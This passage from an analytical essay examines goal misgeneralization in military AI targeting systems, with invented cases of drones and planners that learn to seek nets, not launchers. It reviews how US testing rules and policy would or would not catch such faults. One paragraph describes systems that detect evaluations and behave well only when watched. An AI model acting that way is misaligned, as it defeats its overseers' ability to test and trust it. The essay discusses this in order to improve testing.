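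Some test runs should also last longer than the training runs did, since Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent went wrong only after it had destroyed the monsters. According to the Department of Defense's manual, testing should account for the possibility that training on the same inputs produces different models. For a controller, this means testing the exact version the army will field and repeating the choice test after any retraining.

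Testers need to test a planner on whole searches, in a district where they know the identity of every vehicle, including those the planner never lists. They could run the same search twice, using the prompt to tell the planner in one run that a reviewer will see only its photographs, and in the other that soldiers will inspect every site on the list. A planner that seeks confirmations should drop the ambulances in the second run, while one that seeks nets should keep them.

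This comparison may fail if the planner can tell when it is in a test. Ngo and colleagues describe how a system with enough knowledge of its own situation could behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws in its feedback only when it predicts that nobody will notice. As a simple precedent, they cite digital organisms that evolved to recognise an evaluation, stopped an unwanted behaviour during it and resumed afterwards. Testers could therefore mix test searches with routine ones and avoid wording that appears only in tests. A recogniser that receives a single photograph has much less information for detecting a test, but it can still respond to any visible difference between the test range and the field.

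### What US rules require

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines a failure as any "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed", which is broad enough to include a wrong goal. Its open-ended list of causes includes malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, but does not mention learned goals or misleading cues. The directive focuses mainly on unintended engagements, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A strike on a netted ambulance would count as one, regardless of what went wrong inside the weapon.

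Several of the directive's requirements could still bring the netting fault to light:

- Testing must be realistic and must include analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. Weapons must work as expected against enemies who adapt and take practicable countermeasures, and moving nets from launchers to decoys is an easy one.
- Before fielding, officials must verify that someone can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. This resembles Shah and colleagues' condition that quick tuning can make the system do its intended task, though the directive's aim is repair and not classification.
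- Before fielding, officials must also verify that a monitoring scheme is in place for changes in the environment, the data and the way people use the system. Such monitoring might pick up that medical units had started using nets.

None of these requirements includes testing a suspected cue separately from the target. The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover a planning system that only drafts target lists.

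The 2024 manual is more detailed about data. It requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that testers keep from the developers. The set must represent real operations and include examples unlike those in training. These requirements guard well against memorisation, but testers could meet them with new photographs taken in snow in which every launcher still had a net. The manual also includes a measure of how often a system performs unintended tasks, separate from how often it performs its assigned tasks correctly. This measure could record "finding nets" if a tester had already named it as a possible unintended task.

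The manual focuses on supervised learning, which it calls the most mature area for its procedures. As issued in December 2024, it does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, though the department plans to extend it when test procedures for them mature. It therefore excludes the method by which Centaur and PHANG-MAN learned to fly and the language models in planning agents. The idea of a wrong goal is most useful for these systems. The manual does cover ordinary target classifiers, whose failures are usually better described as "wrong-cue errors".

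The manual covers operational testing, and two newer Department of Defense guidebooks supplement it with guidance on testing during development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) was published in February 2025, and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what testing is required, while guidebooks explain how to do it.

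The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) comes closest to distinguishing wrong goals from malfunctions. It requires national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term separately. Reliability means performing as required without failure under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives.

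On these definitions, a system could be robust and still pursue the wrong objective, as happens in goal misgeneralization. But steerability concerns whether developers can shape a system's objectives, not whether they have succeeded. If an army could easily retrain the invented controller to seek launchers, the drone would be steerable, but it would keep flying to ambulances until the army retrained it.

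The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods. In July, while the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that the update was a chance to tighten the directive's terms, because people routinely confuse labels such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare". The article was about how much a weapon does without a person. A revised definition of failure could also name competent pursuit of an unintended objective as a cause, which would give testers a reason to look for it in systems that pass every accuracy test.

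### The cost of each mistake

Calling a classifier's errors "goals" can lead engineers to look for the wrong problem. They might spend months probing the netting recogniser's weights for an objective, when testing it on a few photographs of launchers without netting would reveal the fault and retraining might correct it. Commanders might also expect the recogniser to seek out nets, which it cannot do, and add safeguards against that.

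The word "goal" can also obscure who was responsible. After a strike on an ambulance, the explanation that "the system had learned its own goal" leaves out the people who chose the photographs, approved the tests and fielded the weapon. The Department of Defense's directive states that personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. Those who favour the broad definition can fairly answer that it concerns what training produced and excuses nobody. In an inquiry, though, a contractor could correctly point out that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the specification and labels are correct. The inquiry would still have to decide whether the contractor should have noticed that every launcher in the photographs had a net.

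Rejecting the concept altogether creates a different problem. Testers who regard every failure as a malfunction may use tests designed for recognisers on agents, especially while the manual has no procedure for reinforcement learning. They would show the invented controller's recogniser thousands of photographs, find that it labels 98 per cent of them correctly, and approve the drone, even if the controller receives correct labels but has learned to fly to nets. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes more generally that technical measures of a module or system may not correspond directly to operational performance.

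The same testers could also choose the wrong repair. If they mistook the drone's flights to ambulances for poor performance, they might order a better sensor or more hours of flight training, and the drone would reach ambulances more often. When testing a planner, they might check every entry on its target list but not check for launchers it had omitted.

An army that buys only recognisers wastes some effort and may confuse an inquiry if it uses the word "goal" too freely, but the crossed trial will find the netting fault whatever the testers call it. Refusing to use the concept is the more dangerous mistake for an army that buys controllers and planners, because its testers would have less reason to run the choice tests and whole searches that could expose a wrong goal before the weapon is in use.
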